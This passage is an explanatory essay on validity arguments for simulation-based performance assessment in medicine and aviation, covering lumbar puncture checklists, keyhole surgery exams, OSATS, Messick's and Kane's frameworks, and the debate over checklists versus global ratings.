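# Validity arguments for simulation-based performance assessment in medicine and aviation

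## Simulated tests and the claims made from them

Simulation-based performance assessment means testing people on an imitation of their work, such as a plastic spine, an actor playing a patient or a replica cockpit on a moving platform. Medicine and aviation rely on it because the real work is often too dangerous for someone unproven, and because real patients and flights vary too much to make a fair exam. Hospitals, licensing bodies, airlines and air forces use the scores to decide who may go on to the real work. A validity argument is an appraisal of whether the evidence supports this use of the scores.

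*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) works through a typical case. A first-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) is learning lumbar puncture, which involves passing a needle between two vertebrae in the lower back to draw fluid from around the spinal cord and nerves. The resident practises on a plastic model and passes a test on it. The hospital then lets the resident try the procedure on a patient with a supervisor present.

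Scotland runs a test of this kind at a national "boot camp", which 106 new internal medicine trainees attended in 2019. *An enhanced approach to simulation-based mastery learning* (Scahill, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) describes how the examiner acts as the trainee's assistant while marking a 23-point checklist. The trainee confirms the patient's identity, rules out contraindications, obtains consent, scrubs, pauses for a safety check and draws simulated cerebrospinal fluid from the model. Trainees who fall short can repeat the test on the spot, and those who fall short again do more training locally.

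The examiner observed only that one trainee, on one occasion, completed enough of the listed steps on one model. From this, the hospital infers that the trainee would have passed with a different examiner, on a different day, or on a model of a heavier patient. It also infers that skill on a plastic model carries over to the back of a living patient, who is anxious and may move, and that this much skill is enough to justify the risk to the patient. The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided this reasoning into a chain of separate inferences, any of which can fail while the others hold.

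A difference in simulator performance may not carry over to patients. In the pilot study *Can simulation-based education and precision teaching improve paediatric trainees’ behavioural fluency*, ten junior doctors who had practised lumbar puncture on a simulator performed it there more accurately than ten senior colleagues who had not. The researchers then checked hospital charts and found no significant difference between the two groups with real patients. The doctors had done too few real punctures to support a firm conclusion, but the simulator scores alone would have suggested that the juniors would do better with patients.

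Training on simulators seems to help. *Positive effects of lumbar puncture simulation training for medical students* followed 41 students onto the wards and found that 67% of those with simulator training succeeded on their first attempt on a patient, compared with 14% of those without. This result doesn't show whether the students with the highest simulator scores were the ones who succeeded, and the hospital's decision about its resident depends on that. Researchers seldom check this. The scoping review *Training and assessment of skills in neuraxial space access* lists five studies that gathered validity evidence for lumbar puncture tests, and all five did so on simulators.

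### The main kinds of simulated test

A part-task trainer reproduces one part of the body or one piece of a procedure. Examples are the plastic spine and the box in which surgeons take the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS), an exam in keyhole surgery that dates from 2004. *We're talking about practice* (Falco, Dunaway and colleagues, 2025) lists the exam's five tasks: peg transfer, pattern cutting, tying off with a loop, and two kinds of suturing. *The development of an eye movement-based deep learning system* describes the peg transfer: the candidate picks up six plastic rings one at a time with one instrument, passes each in mid-air to the other instrument and sets it on a peg, then moves them all back. The time limit is 300 seconds, and candidates lose points for rings dropped out of view. The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) makes FLS a condition of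 starting certification as a general surgeon. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology (ABOG) has required a surgical skills programme since 2019–20, and its *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery* page lists FLS as one of two ways to meet the requirement.

Virtual-reality surgical simulators replace the physical target with a computer model, and software scores the performance. On the Eyesi, an eye-surgery simulator, the trainee inserts probes into a model head while looking through a binocular viewer. According to *Does Cataract Surgery Simulation Correlate with Real-life Experience?*, the simulator scores each task from 0 to 100 on the time taken, movement of the eye, damage to tissues such as the cornea and lens, and whether the trainee finished. Training programmes use such scores to decide when a trainee is ready to move on, and some certifying bodies use them too. Under the American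 Board of Surgery's *Flexible Endoscopy Curriculum*, residents must pass the Fundamentals of Endoscopic Surgery before sitting the board's written exam. SAGES (2024), the society of endoscopic surgeons that runs the programme, uses a virtual-reality simulator for the hands-on part.

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, covers a wider range of work. Candidates move round a circuit of short, standardized stations, many with actors playing patients, and do a different task at each, such as taking a history, examining a knee or explaining a diagnosis to a worried parent. Medical schools use OSCEs to decide who graduates. Some licensing bodies use them to decide who may practise, as the UK's General Medical Council does for many doctors who qualified abroad.

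The aviation counterpart is the full flight simulator, a replica of one aircraft type's cockpit with a motion platform and a projected outside view. An examiner can simulate an engine fire just after take-off, which would be too dangerous to start in an aircraft carrying passengers. Airlines and regulators use the simulator to decide whether a pilot may fly a given aircraft type and, at regular checks afterwards, whether the pilot may keep flying it.

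Air forces and flight schools also test applicants before they have flown at all. In these computer or apparatus tests, an applicant might, for example, use a joystick and pedals to keep a cursor on a moving target while attending to a second task. The schools and air forces use the scores to decide whom to train. The claim is therefore about learning, not current flying ability: high scorers are more likely to get through the course.

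The same test can be used to support different claims. FLS began as a check on surgeons near the end of training, and Falco and colleagues report that only 12% of the residents who took it between 2004 and 2009 were juniors. By 2020, about a third of the junior residents in one survey had already completed it, and *A Recommendation for FLS Certification for General Surgery Residents* (2026) proposes certifying residents by the end of their second year. A pass used to mean that a surgeon about to qualify had the minimum skills, but it now comes closer to meaning that a junior is ready to start learning in the operating room. Evidence for the first claim doesn't automatically support the second. The American Board of Surgery's booklet warns that the board's own certificate does not imply competence in the full range of complex procedures, and it leaves decisions about who may perform which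 operation to local bodies.

### Constructs, criteria and correlations

A construct is the ability or attribute that a test is meant to measure. Cook and Hatala note that lumbar puncture involves several constructs: knowing when the procedure is safe, being able to do it, and working well with others while doing it. Each construct needs its own test. The score is the number, or the pass or fail, that an examiner or program records from the performance.

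The criterion is the real-world performance or outcome that the score is supposed to predict. For the resident, it might be whether the first attempt on a patient yields fluid, or how many patients develop a headache afterwards. Criteria also have faults. Some patients' backs are harder to puncture than others, and a supervisor's rating may partly reflect how much the supervisor likes the trainee.

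Reliability is the extent to which scores would stay the same with other raters, tasks or occasions. In *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture*, Xie, Grimstrup and colleagues (2023) had 110 people perform the same simulated puncture twice and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two attempts. They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as scores on the items in a test become more strongly correlated. They got 0.81, just above the 0.8 they give as the minimum for high-stakes exams. In *Simulation of advanced cataract surgery*, Jacobsen, Konge and colleagues (2020) got 0.63 for a test on the Eyesi simulator.

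These reliability figures depend on the people tested as well as on the test. Cook and Hatala note that reliability tends to be lower in groups of similar ability. Xie and colleagues tested people ranging from students who had never attempted a lumbar puncture to physicians who had done more than fifty, so their figures would probably be lower in a class of residents at the same stage. High reliability also does not guarantee that the test measures the right thing, since a score can be perfectly repeatable and unrelated to the criterion.

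The usual measure of how well a score predicts a criterion is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 meaning that the criterion rises in exact step with the score. If both are expressed in standard deviations from their averages (the standard deviation being a measure of how widely people spread around the average), the best straight-line prediction is simple:

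predicted criterion = *r* × test score

A candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is ahead of about 84% of candidates. If the correlation between test scores and real performance is 0.2, the best guess is that this candidate will be 0.2 standard deviations above average in real work. If the correlation is 0.5, the best guess is 0.5 standard deviations above average. The table shows what these correlations imply if scores and real performance both follow a bell curve.

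| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in real performance that the score accounts for (*r*²) | 4% | 25% |
| Predicted real-world standing of a candidate at the 84th percentile on the test | 58th percentile | 69th percentile |
| Chance that this candidate proves below average in real work | 42% | 28% |
| Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half in real work (50% by luck) | 56% | 67% |

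A correlation of 0.2 is close to useless for deciding whether a particular resident should approach a particular patient, but it can still be worth having for an air force with thousands of applicants. If the air force admits the top tenth on the test, its intake will average about 0.35 standard deviations better than the applicants as a whole, or about 0.88 better if the correlation is 0.5. Many of the individual choices will still be wrong, but for selection on that scale the average may be what matters.

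### Realism and validity

Physical fidelity is how real a simulator looks and feels, while validity is whether a conclusion drawn from its scores is justified. The two are easy to confuse because a convincing simulator makes its scores seem more trustworthy than they may be.

Xie and colleagues tested a lumbar puncture simulator in which the candidate treats a virtual patient, a 52-year-old man who has had a headache for six days. The candidate works with hand controllers that give force feedback, and the software records 59 measures. The researchers kept the 25 measures that were neither too easy nor too hard and that separated strong candidates from weak ones. Ten of these concern disinfection and draping, six diagnosis, five preparation, two marking the site and two the local anaesthetic. None concerns the passage of the spinal needle. At the researchers' pass mark, 22 of 73 students with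 no training in lumbar puncture passed, and 5 of 19 experienced physicians failed.

Xie and colleagues consider the evidence for the test's validity solid, though they concede that the test is unbalanced and that the feel of the needle needs work. Their verdict looks too generous if a pass is supposed to mean that a trainee can get a needle into the spinal canal. The same scores may be adequate if a pass means only that the trainee knows how to prepare the patient and keep the field sterile. This is why Cook and Hatala insist that validity belongs to interpretations and uses of scores, not to the instrument itself.

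Following a target with a joystick looks and feels very little like flying, but scores on such tasks have long shown modest correlations with success in pilot training. Those correlations are enough to justify an air force's use of the scores to choose trainees.

Such a crude imitation probably works because it makes some of the same demands as the job, whatever it looks like. Teachers of ultrasound-guided access to blood vessels use chicken breast, which *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* notes bears no resemblance to a human body but has physical properties that suit the task. This example concerns teaching, so it shows nothing about test scores. *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* reports that the same reasoning has led some researchers to propose replacing the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional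 task alignment". *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* makes a similar argument about virtual reality, that lifelike graphics make people more eager to train but are unlikely to be what makes the skill transfer.

People in aviation have argued for years over whether flight simulators need to move. Pilots prefer simulators with motion and fly better in them. *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments* points out that neither pilots' approval nor their performance in the simulator is evidence of transfer to a real aircraft.

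### Human uplift studies

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence has produced a newer kind of simulated test. In a human uplift study, researchers give some participants access to an AI system and withhold it from others, usually at random, and compare how well the two groups perform a task. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Seven of the 16 studies discussed were meant to gauge the potential for serious misuse. Participants in misuse studies attempt a proxy task, which is a safe and lawful substitute for a harmful one such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a network. The participants are often students or professionals standing in for attackers. Readers of these studies want to know how much AI would help someone attempting the real task. One interviewee, who was working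 on a cybersecurity study, worried about whether its tasks were realistic enough and asked, if they weren't, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" A hospital can check its lumbar puncture test by counting how often its residents succeed with real patients, but researchers studying misuse can't make a similar check, because they can't stage a real attack and couldn't ethically stand by and watch one.

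## Validity as an argument, from Messick to Kane

For much of the twentieth century, test developers divided validity into types. The oldest was criterion validity, which requires scores to predict an outcome that people care about. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, recounts that before the 1940s developers generally treated a test as valid for anything it predicted. A hospital could apply this idea to lumbar puncture by correlating residents' simulator scores with supervisors' ratings of their performance on patients. But the hospital would then need a second criterion to validate the ratings, and a third to validate the second. This regress is least troubling when the test is almost identical to the job.

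A test had content validity if its tasks fairly sampled the work. This suits a geometry exam, because the course objectives define what there is to sample. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl added construct validity for attributes such as anxiety, which have neither an agreed list of tasks nor an obvious outcome to predict. Researchers had to set out a theory of how the attribute relates to other things and check whether scores fit it. For example, they might expect anxiety scores to rise with depression scores and fall as self-esteem rises.

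Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, rejected this division in a 1989 handbook chapter and again in 1995. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he objects that the three types had become "separate and substitutable". If one type can stand in for another, a simulator manufacturer could defend a checklist by reporting that a panel of anaesthetists agreed it covers the right steps, without checking whether high scorers can do the procedure. Messick also complains that the old types left out what happens when people act on the scores.

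Messick replaced content, criterion and construct validity with a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Evidence about content and criteria still counts, but only as part of the case for what a score means. He called this unified concept construct validity, although that was already the name of one of the types he was replacing.

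Messick did not require any one kind of evidence. Researchers sometimes can't compare scores with a real outcome because they have too few people, the outcome measure is contaminated, or the people they can observe span only a narrow range of scores. In such cases, Messick allowed them to rely on other evidence, especially about what the test measures and how that relates to the real task, provided they made a compelling argument that this evidence was enough.

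### How a score can mislead

Messick named two threats that he thought were present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out something important about the attribute it is meant to measure. Xie and colleagues' lumbar puncture test is a clear case if a pass is supposed to show skill at the whole procedure, because the test does not score use of the needle.

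Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ between people for reasons unrelated to the attribute the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard for some candidates. An experienced physician who has never held a virtual-reality controller may lose marks for handling it clumsily. It can also make a test too easy. If earlier candidates' needles have left a visible track in the plastic skin, the next candidate can follow it without feeling for the gap between the vertebrae. Messick thought realistic simulations were especially prone to this problem because people manage a complex situation by picking up clues from it, and the clues in a simulation may not be the ones that matter in real work.

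What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Skill at calming a frightened patient would contaminate scores on a test of needle handling alone, but it belongs in a test used to decide whether a resident is ready to perform the procedure on a person.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three American professional bodies, adopted Messick's approach in 1999 and kept it in 2014. It groups validity evidence under five headings. (Messick's 1995 list has six, with generalizability as a separate item.) The examples below illustrate what researchers could do under each heading.

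| Source of evidence | What researchers examine | Example from a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks and scoring items reflect the construct | Surgeons compare the tasks in a keyhole-surgery box with the movements that real operations require |
| Response process | What examinees and raters actually think and do, compared with what the test assumes | Pilots think aloud during a simulated engine fire, to reveal whether they are diagnosing it or merely expecting it |
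| Internal structure | How the parts of the test relate to each other and to the construct | Analysts check whether OSCE candidates who do well at one communication station also do well at the others |
| Relationships with other variables | Whether scores rise and fall with the things they should, and not with things they shouldn't | Researchers compare eye-surgery simulator scores with complications in later operations, and with hours spent on video games |
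| Consequences | What the test and the decisions based on it do to people | A hospital tracks patients' complications after it introduces a lumbar puncture test, and asks whether the residents it held back benefited |

Cook and Hatala note that this list gives incomplete guidance on which evidence matters most for a particular decision. A research team can fill in four rows of the table with readily available data and still lack evidence for the fifth, even when the decision depends on it.

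### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane dealt with this by starting from the decision. He set out his approach in 1992, developed it in a 2006 handbook chapter, and explained it most fully in a 73-page article, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). Medical educators usually describe the approach as four inferences.

The scoring inference runs from an observed performance to a score that captures it, and it fails if the examiner misreads the checklist. The generalization inference runs from the sampled tasks and raters to all those the test could have used. It fails if a resident who did well on one model would have done badly on another. The extrapolation inference runs from performance on the test to performance in the real world. The implications inference runs from the score to a decision, such as pass or fail, and its consequences. *A contemporary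 approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to Kane's framework for medical educators, calls this last step the most important because every assessment exists to support a decision.

Kane also separated two stages of argument. The interpretation-use argument comes before the evidence and lists the claims and assumptions that a proposed use of scores depends on. Cook and Hatala add that the doubtful ones should be listed first. They compare this stage to stating a hypothesis before running an experiment, and warn that researchers who skip it tend to report evidence on whatever is easy to test. In the validity argument, which comes after the evidence, researchers assess whether the evidence supports the interpretation and use. Cook and Hatala compare the researcher at this stage to a lawyer addressing a jury, because whoever wants to use the test must make the final judgement.

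Sometimes the right response to weak evidence is to make a narrower claim. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply Kane's approach to tests of machine-learning models and include an explicit step in which researchers narrow the intended inference to fit the evidence, then check it again. Similarly, a hospital that had tested its residents only on a model of a slim adult could keep the test but treat a pass as evidence of skill with slim adults only.

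Kane's 1992 article examined seven assumptions behind a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick pointed out that none of them concerned the way the test added up its marks. A simple total lets a student make up for weakness in some algebra skills with strength in others, even though calculus may require the weak ones. Similarly, a lumbar puncture checklist scored this way could let a trainee contaminate the needle and still pass on marks for obtaining consent and checking the patient's identity. Messick offered his own list of evidence as a way to catch assumptions the argument had missed, which seems a good reason to use the two frameworks together.

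### The lumbar puncture argument, link by link

Cook and Hatala want a pass to mean that their resident is ready for a supervised attempt on a patient. They choose a published checklist that its developers had used with new emergency medicine residents, and compare the existing evidence with the evidence they would like.

The scoring inference requires evidence that the items are relevant, that raters understand how to use them, and that scoring from video gives similar results to scoring in the room. The published evidence covers the items, which the developers chose by breaking the procedure down into steps and having experts agree on which to include.

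For generalization, Cook and Hatala want residents to perform enough simulated punctures, on patients of varied build, with scores that are consistent across performances and raters. The evidence they found is good agreement between raters in the original study and two later ones. They call this reasonable, which seems generous, because agreement about one puncture on one plastic back doesn't show how the resident would manage on a heavier patient. The hospital plans to measure consistency between cases once the test is running.

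The extrapolation evidence should ideally show that simulator scores correlate with measures of real practice, such as supervisors' ratings or harm to patients. Cook and Hatala found that residents with more experience scored higher, that scores rose after training, and that raters who used the checklist to observe real punctures picked up important errors. This evidence is indirect. Experienced residents would also score higher if the checklist mostly measured familiarity with sterile procedure. The study of real punctures showed that the checklist is usable at the bedside, but a resident's score on the model might still be unrelated to the errors that raters see there. Cook and Hatala acknowledge that nobody had directly compared performance on the simulator with performance on patients.

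As evidence for the implications inference, they hope to find that residents feel better prepared, that those sent for more training think the time was well spent, and that complications fall in the following year. They found one study that counted the practice attempts people needed to reach competence on the simulator. The count helps a hospital plan its teaching, but it is not evidence about patients.

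Cook and Hatala conclude that the evidence supports this use "reasonably well", and they would adopt the checklist while collecting the missing evidence. To fill the largest gap, they would correlate simulator scores with ratings of the same residents at work. Their conclusion is defensible mainly because the supervisor, an experienced doctor, can take over if the test passes someone who isn't ready. They say that the amount of evidence needed depends on the risk of a wrong decision, and supervision keeps that risk fairly low.

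They then suppose that an examining body wants to use the same checklist for a different decision: whether to certify neurology trainees at the end of their training. A pass would now have to mean that the doctor can perform lumbar punctures alone, on a variety of patients.

The analysis of the procedure's steps still has some value, since the steps are much the same. Agreement between raters is no longer enough for generalization, because a certified neurologist will meet elderly patients, obese patients and others on whom the procedure is difficult, and the exam has to sample that range. Comparisons by experience are no longer enough for extrapolation. The examining body needs a stronger correlation between simulated and real performance, because no supervisor will be there to correct its mistakes. The count of practice attempts is of almost no use. The examining body needs evidence that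 the pass mark separates competent doctors from incompetent ones.

The checklist and the studies of it are the same, but the decision is now certification, and Cook and Hatala conclude that the existing evidence does not support that use. The examining body would have to find another test, build one, or collect the missing evidence.

### Weak links and missing joins

The certification case fails even though its scoring evidence is respectable. Kane explains that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and that strong evidence elsewhere doesn't compensate. Each inference starts from the previous conclusion, so the chain supports the decision only if every inference holds.

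Suppose a hospital is 95% confident in each of three links in the argument and 50% confident in the fourth, extrapolation. Its confidence that all four hold can't exceed 50%, and if the links fail independently it is about 43%. Raising confidence in the three strong links to 100% would increase that figure only to 50%, while raising only confidence in extrapolation, from 50% to 80%, would increase it to about 69%. A fourth study of agreement between raters is therefore a poor use of money when nobody has studied how the residents perform with real patients.

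Kane's principle assumes that the links form a chain in the first place. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, a preprint about tests of AI systems, argues that they often don't. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, each with enough evidence behind it, then

Warranted(C₁) and Warranted(C₂) does not imply Warranted(C₁ followed by C₂)

The simplest way for this to happen is that the two studies examine different things. Reynolds asks analysts to record five things wherever an argument moves from one study to the next: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Any mismatch needs its own evidence. In one of his hypothetical examples, an AI model in one study correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. In a second study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts by an application that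 searches for its own sources. These results don't establish that the reviewed drafts are sound. The application might overlook a controlling case in a fifth of them, and neither study would show this, because the first didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

The lumbar puncture argument applies evidence from one group to another in this way. The checklist's developers studied emergency medicine residents, while Cook and Hatala's hospital trains internal medicine residents. The study of real punctures appeared in a journal of paediatric emergency care, so its patients were presumably children, while the hospital's are adults. These differences may be harmless, but someone has to show that they are, because having "lumbar puncture" in both titles doesn't establish it.

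Two studies can also match on every point and still fail to combine. Suppose one study shows how well a simulator score *B* predicts a supervisor's rating *D*, and another shows how well the rating predicts success with patients, *Z*. Reynolds gives the formula for getting from *B* to *Z*:

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*), summed over every possible rating *d*

The first study supplies the second term on the right. The other study supplies P(*Z* | *D*), the chance of success given the rating, but the formula needs the chance of success given both the rating and the simulator score. P(*Z* | *D*) can replace that probability if the simulator score adds no information about success once the rating is known.

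Supervisors' ratings can correlate strongly with both simulator scores and success with patients even when the scores and success are uncorrelated. Suppose supervisors give equal weight to preparation and needle handling, and these two skills are unrelated among the residents. Suppose also that the simulator measures only preparation and that success with patients depends only on needle handling. Ignoring measurement error, the rating correlates at 0.71 with both the simulator score and success, but the correlation between the score and success is zero. Among residents with the same rating, those who prepared better must have handled the needle worse.

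The most direct remedy is to follow the same residents from the simulator to their patients and compare each resident's score with their own results. A hospital that only counts how often its residents succeed learns something useful about its training programme and may have grounds for letting them continue. Reynolds would call this replacement, because the new evidence does not involve the test scores and leaves the test's validity argument unchanged.

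Reynolds reasonably says that a fully specified argument would already include these assumptions, and he doesn't claim to have found a flaw in Kane's theory. But researchers usually assemble validity arguments from studies that other people did for other purposes, which makes the assumptions that connect those studies easy to overlook.

### Disputes over what validity is

Some theorists, unlike Messick and Kane, think validity is a property of the test itself rather than of how its scores are interpreted and used. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, a thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise.

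This idea is attractive partly because it is strict about correlation. Simulator scores might track skill with real patients only because both rise with years in the job, and Borsboom and colleagues would not call that measurement. Their definition also raises the awkward question of whether "lumbar puncture skill" is a single attribute behind the scores or a loose collection of abilities. A hospital could fill in all four of Kane's links without considering that question.

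Still, a hospital needs to know more than whether a test meets this definition. Even if real differences in skill with a plastic model cause all the differences in scores, the skill might not carry over to patients, or the pass mark might be too low. An air force's joystick tests, by contrast, can help it choose trainees even if psychologists never agree on which attribute causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's describing what validity is and Kane's describing how to justify a claim from scores. That seems right for most practical purposes. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, since Hathcoat shows that Messick himself believed in traits that exist independently of attempts to measure them.

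A second group of critics would keep social consequences out of validity. They argue that whether a score means what people think it means is a scientific question, that whether using it does more good than harm is partly a matter of values, and that one word shouldn't cover both. Messick had encouraged this complaint with a two-by-two grid that crossed evidence and consequences with interpretation and use, though he admitted that its cells overlapped. Shepard (2016) defends the broad definition against calls for a narrower, technical one, but calls the grid a mistake because it suggested that its categories could be separated. She argues that people always design tests for a purpose, so researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses.

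Messick held that a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only when it comes from a flaw in the test, a narrower position than his critics sometimes suppose. For example, a virtual-reality exam has a validity problem if older doctors fail it more often because they are unused to the controllers. If they fail more often because their technique is worse, the exam is working, and how to respond is a policy question.

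Kane separates the judgement about what scores mean from the judgement about how they are used, but requires both. Bad consequences can rule out a use of scores without overturning their interpretation, and a sound interpretation doesn't by itself justify a use. Cook and Hatala give a medical parallel in the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. When they wrote, doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening, because it led to needless biopsies and to treatment that often did patients no good. It remained useful for monitoring men already diagnosed. Under the narrow definition of validity, the test was valid but screening with it was unjustified, while under the broad definition the screening use was itself invalid. Under either definition, the doctor needs to know what happens to the patients. The main danger of the narrow definition is that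 researchers will leave consequences for others to study, when they already study them less than almost anything else.

The last objection comes from supporters of Kane's approach who want to extend it. *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework* (Dai, Vu and colleagues, 2024) recommends the seven inferences that researchers use to validate language tests. This version starts with a domain description, to check that the tasks reflect the real work. It adds an explanation step before extrapolation, to check that scores reflect the theoretical construct, and splits implications into decisions and consequences.

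Dai and colleagues support their case by reclassifying the evidence in six health professions education studies that had used Kane's four inferences. The studies had placed the same kind of evidence under different inferences. Some put the choice of a pass mark under scoring, and others put it under implications. One study put work on defining the domain under generalization, and another put it under extrapolation. Two tests that both have "extrapolation evidence" may therefore have quite different kinds of evidence.

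Dai and colleagues chose the six studies deliberately, so the comparison can't show how common the confusion is. The confusion is also mostly about labels, and an analyst can already write any of the extra steps into an interpretation-use argument as an assumption. Dai and colleagues say that their seven-part framework isn't fixed. Of their additions, the domain description looks the most useful for simulators, because it requires developers to study the real job before they build the test. A team that had first listed what goes wrong in real lumbar punctures would have been unlikely to design a scoring system that left out the needle.

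## Scoring a performance and generalizing from a few tasks

An examiner can score a performance by ticking off actions on a checklist or by rating its overall quality. Scores can also be based on the simulator's recordings of how long a task took, how far the instruments travelled and how many errors the candidate made.

Examiners who are not specialists can often use a checklist, and the completed list shows the candidate what went wrong. However, Cook and Hatala call the apparent objectivity of checklists largely an illusion, because it may take an expert to recognise whether a candidate did a step properly, and yes-or-no scoring doesn't record anything in between. Writing the list also requires judgement. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count, especially for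 physical examination, where opinions vary with specialty and place of training.

A global rating requires an expert rater, but it can reflect hesitation or clumsiness that no checklist includes. The same rating scale can also be used for many procedures, whereas each procedure needs its own checklist.

### OSATS and the case against checklists

The Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which a group in Toronto modelled on the OSCE, uses both methods. Surgical residents move through six or eight stations, with a fixed time at each to perform a procedure on a live animal or a bench model. A surgeon watches and completes a checklist for that procedure, then rates the resident from 1 to 5 on seven general aspects of technique. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) reproduces the rating scale, which describes performance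 at scores of 1, 3 and 5. The table paraphrases the descriptions for 1 and 5.

| Aspect | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Often uses needless force or causes damage | Handles tissue well throughout |
| Time and motion | Makes many unnecessary movements | Wastes no movement |
| Instrument handling | Is repeatedly tentative or awkward | Moves fluidly |
| Knowledge of instruments | Often asks for or uses the wrong one | Clearly knows all those required |
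| Use of assistants | Places them badly or ignores them | Makes the best use of them at all times |
| Flow of operation | Often stops or has to discuss the next move | Goes effortlessly from step to step |
| Knowledge of procedure | Needs instruction at most steps | Knows every aspect |

If the examiner adds up the ratings, a resident who scores 1 for respect for tissue and 5 for everything else gets 31 out of 35. So a global scale, like a checklist, can hide a dangerous weakness.

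In early studies of OSATS, global ratings performed better than checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), 20 residents took the exam on both live animals and bench models. Global ratings distinguished between levels of training in both versions, and checklists did not, but a study of 20 people can easily miss a real difference. In *Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination* (Reznick, Regehr and colleagues, 1997), 48 residents took an eight-station version, and training had a clear effect on both measures. Reliability across stations was 0.78 for the checklists and 0.85 for the global ratings.

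The smaller study also concluded that bench models and live animals give equivalent results, which overstates its evidence. Even after correction for measurement error, scores on the two versions correlated at about 0.7, so they shared only about half of the variation in skill.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) then compared the two methods directly and found that experts' global ratings were more reliable across stations than checklists and tracked level of training better. Adding the checklist did not improve the global rating. A year later, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) became the best-known criticism of checklists. Checklists may miss expertise because they reward thoroughness. A student who asks twenty routine questions earns twenty marks, while an experienced doctor may reach the diagnosis after asking six and earn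 fewer marks.

According to Wood and Pugh (2019), that finding became doctrine in medical education even though it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They re-examined it using 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 fitted neither pattern.

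A systematic review by Cook, Hatala and colleagues examined simulation studies that had used both checklists and global ratings. Average agreement between raters was almost the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Reliability across stations was 0.69 for checklists and 0.80 for global ratings. This second difference does not by itself show that global ratings capture more of what matters, because an examiner who uses the same general headings at every station is likely to produce more consistent scores than one who marks a different list of actions each time.

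The evidence no longer supports a general preference for global ratings. Much of the early case against checklists came from studies that shared an author, Regehr, and the wider evidence is more favorable to checklists. The items on a checklist probably matter more than the format. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examination in which checklists limited to items that help distinguish between diagnoses gave more generalizable scores than exhaustive ones. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, note that many checklists have already moved from simple yes-or-no items towards key features that can carry different weights.

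### Scores from sensors and software

Automatic scoring removes the need for an examiner to watch. Moorthy and colleagues describe a device from Imperial College London that tracks sensors on the backs of the surgeon's hands and calculates the number and speed of movements, the distance the hands travel and the time taken. Experienced keyhole surgeons make fewer movements and follow shorter paths. Virtual-reality simulators can also record errors made with the instruments.

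Time is the easiest of these to record, but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because it does not directly measure quality and, in real operations, also depends on the patient and the team. Path length has a similar weakness, because a surgeon who pauses to check the anatomy may move the instruments further but operate more safely. Some researchers therefore examine the finished work, measuring how much a stitched blood vessel leaks or using a tensiometer to test how well a knot holds. These measures are closer to what a patient needs, though they can miss damage the surgeon did along the way.

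Newer software uses artificial intelligence to score video of the operation. Developers typically train a model on recordings that surgeons have already rated, then check whether its ratings of new recordings are similar to the surgeons'. The surgeons' inconsistency limits how close the match can be. If the reliability of their ratings is 0.64, a program that recovered the true quality of every performance would still correlate with those ratings at only √0.64, or 0.80. A much higher correlation might mean that the program had learned the raters' biases, or that the same surgeons appeared in both the training and the test recordings. Testing the program on surgeons and hospitals that were absent from the training recordings is more convincing. A program that passes this test can save experts a great deal of marking, but it will probably miss what they miss, and its agreement with them does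 not show whether the ratings predict complications.

### Case specificity

Even a perfect score on one clinical task may poorly predict performance on another, a problem medical educators call case specificity. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, studied this problem in 18 certified anaesthetists. Each took charge of two simulated emergencies, a toxic reaction to local anaesthetic and either malignant hyperthermia (a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs) or hidden bleeding during surgery. Two trained raters scored each recording separately for technical management and for behaviour such as communication and teamwork.

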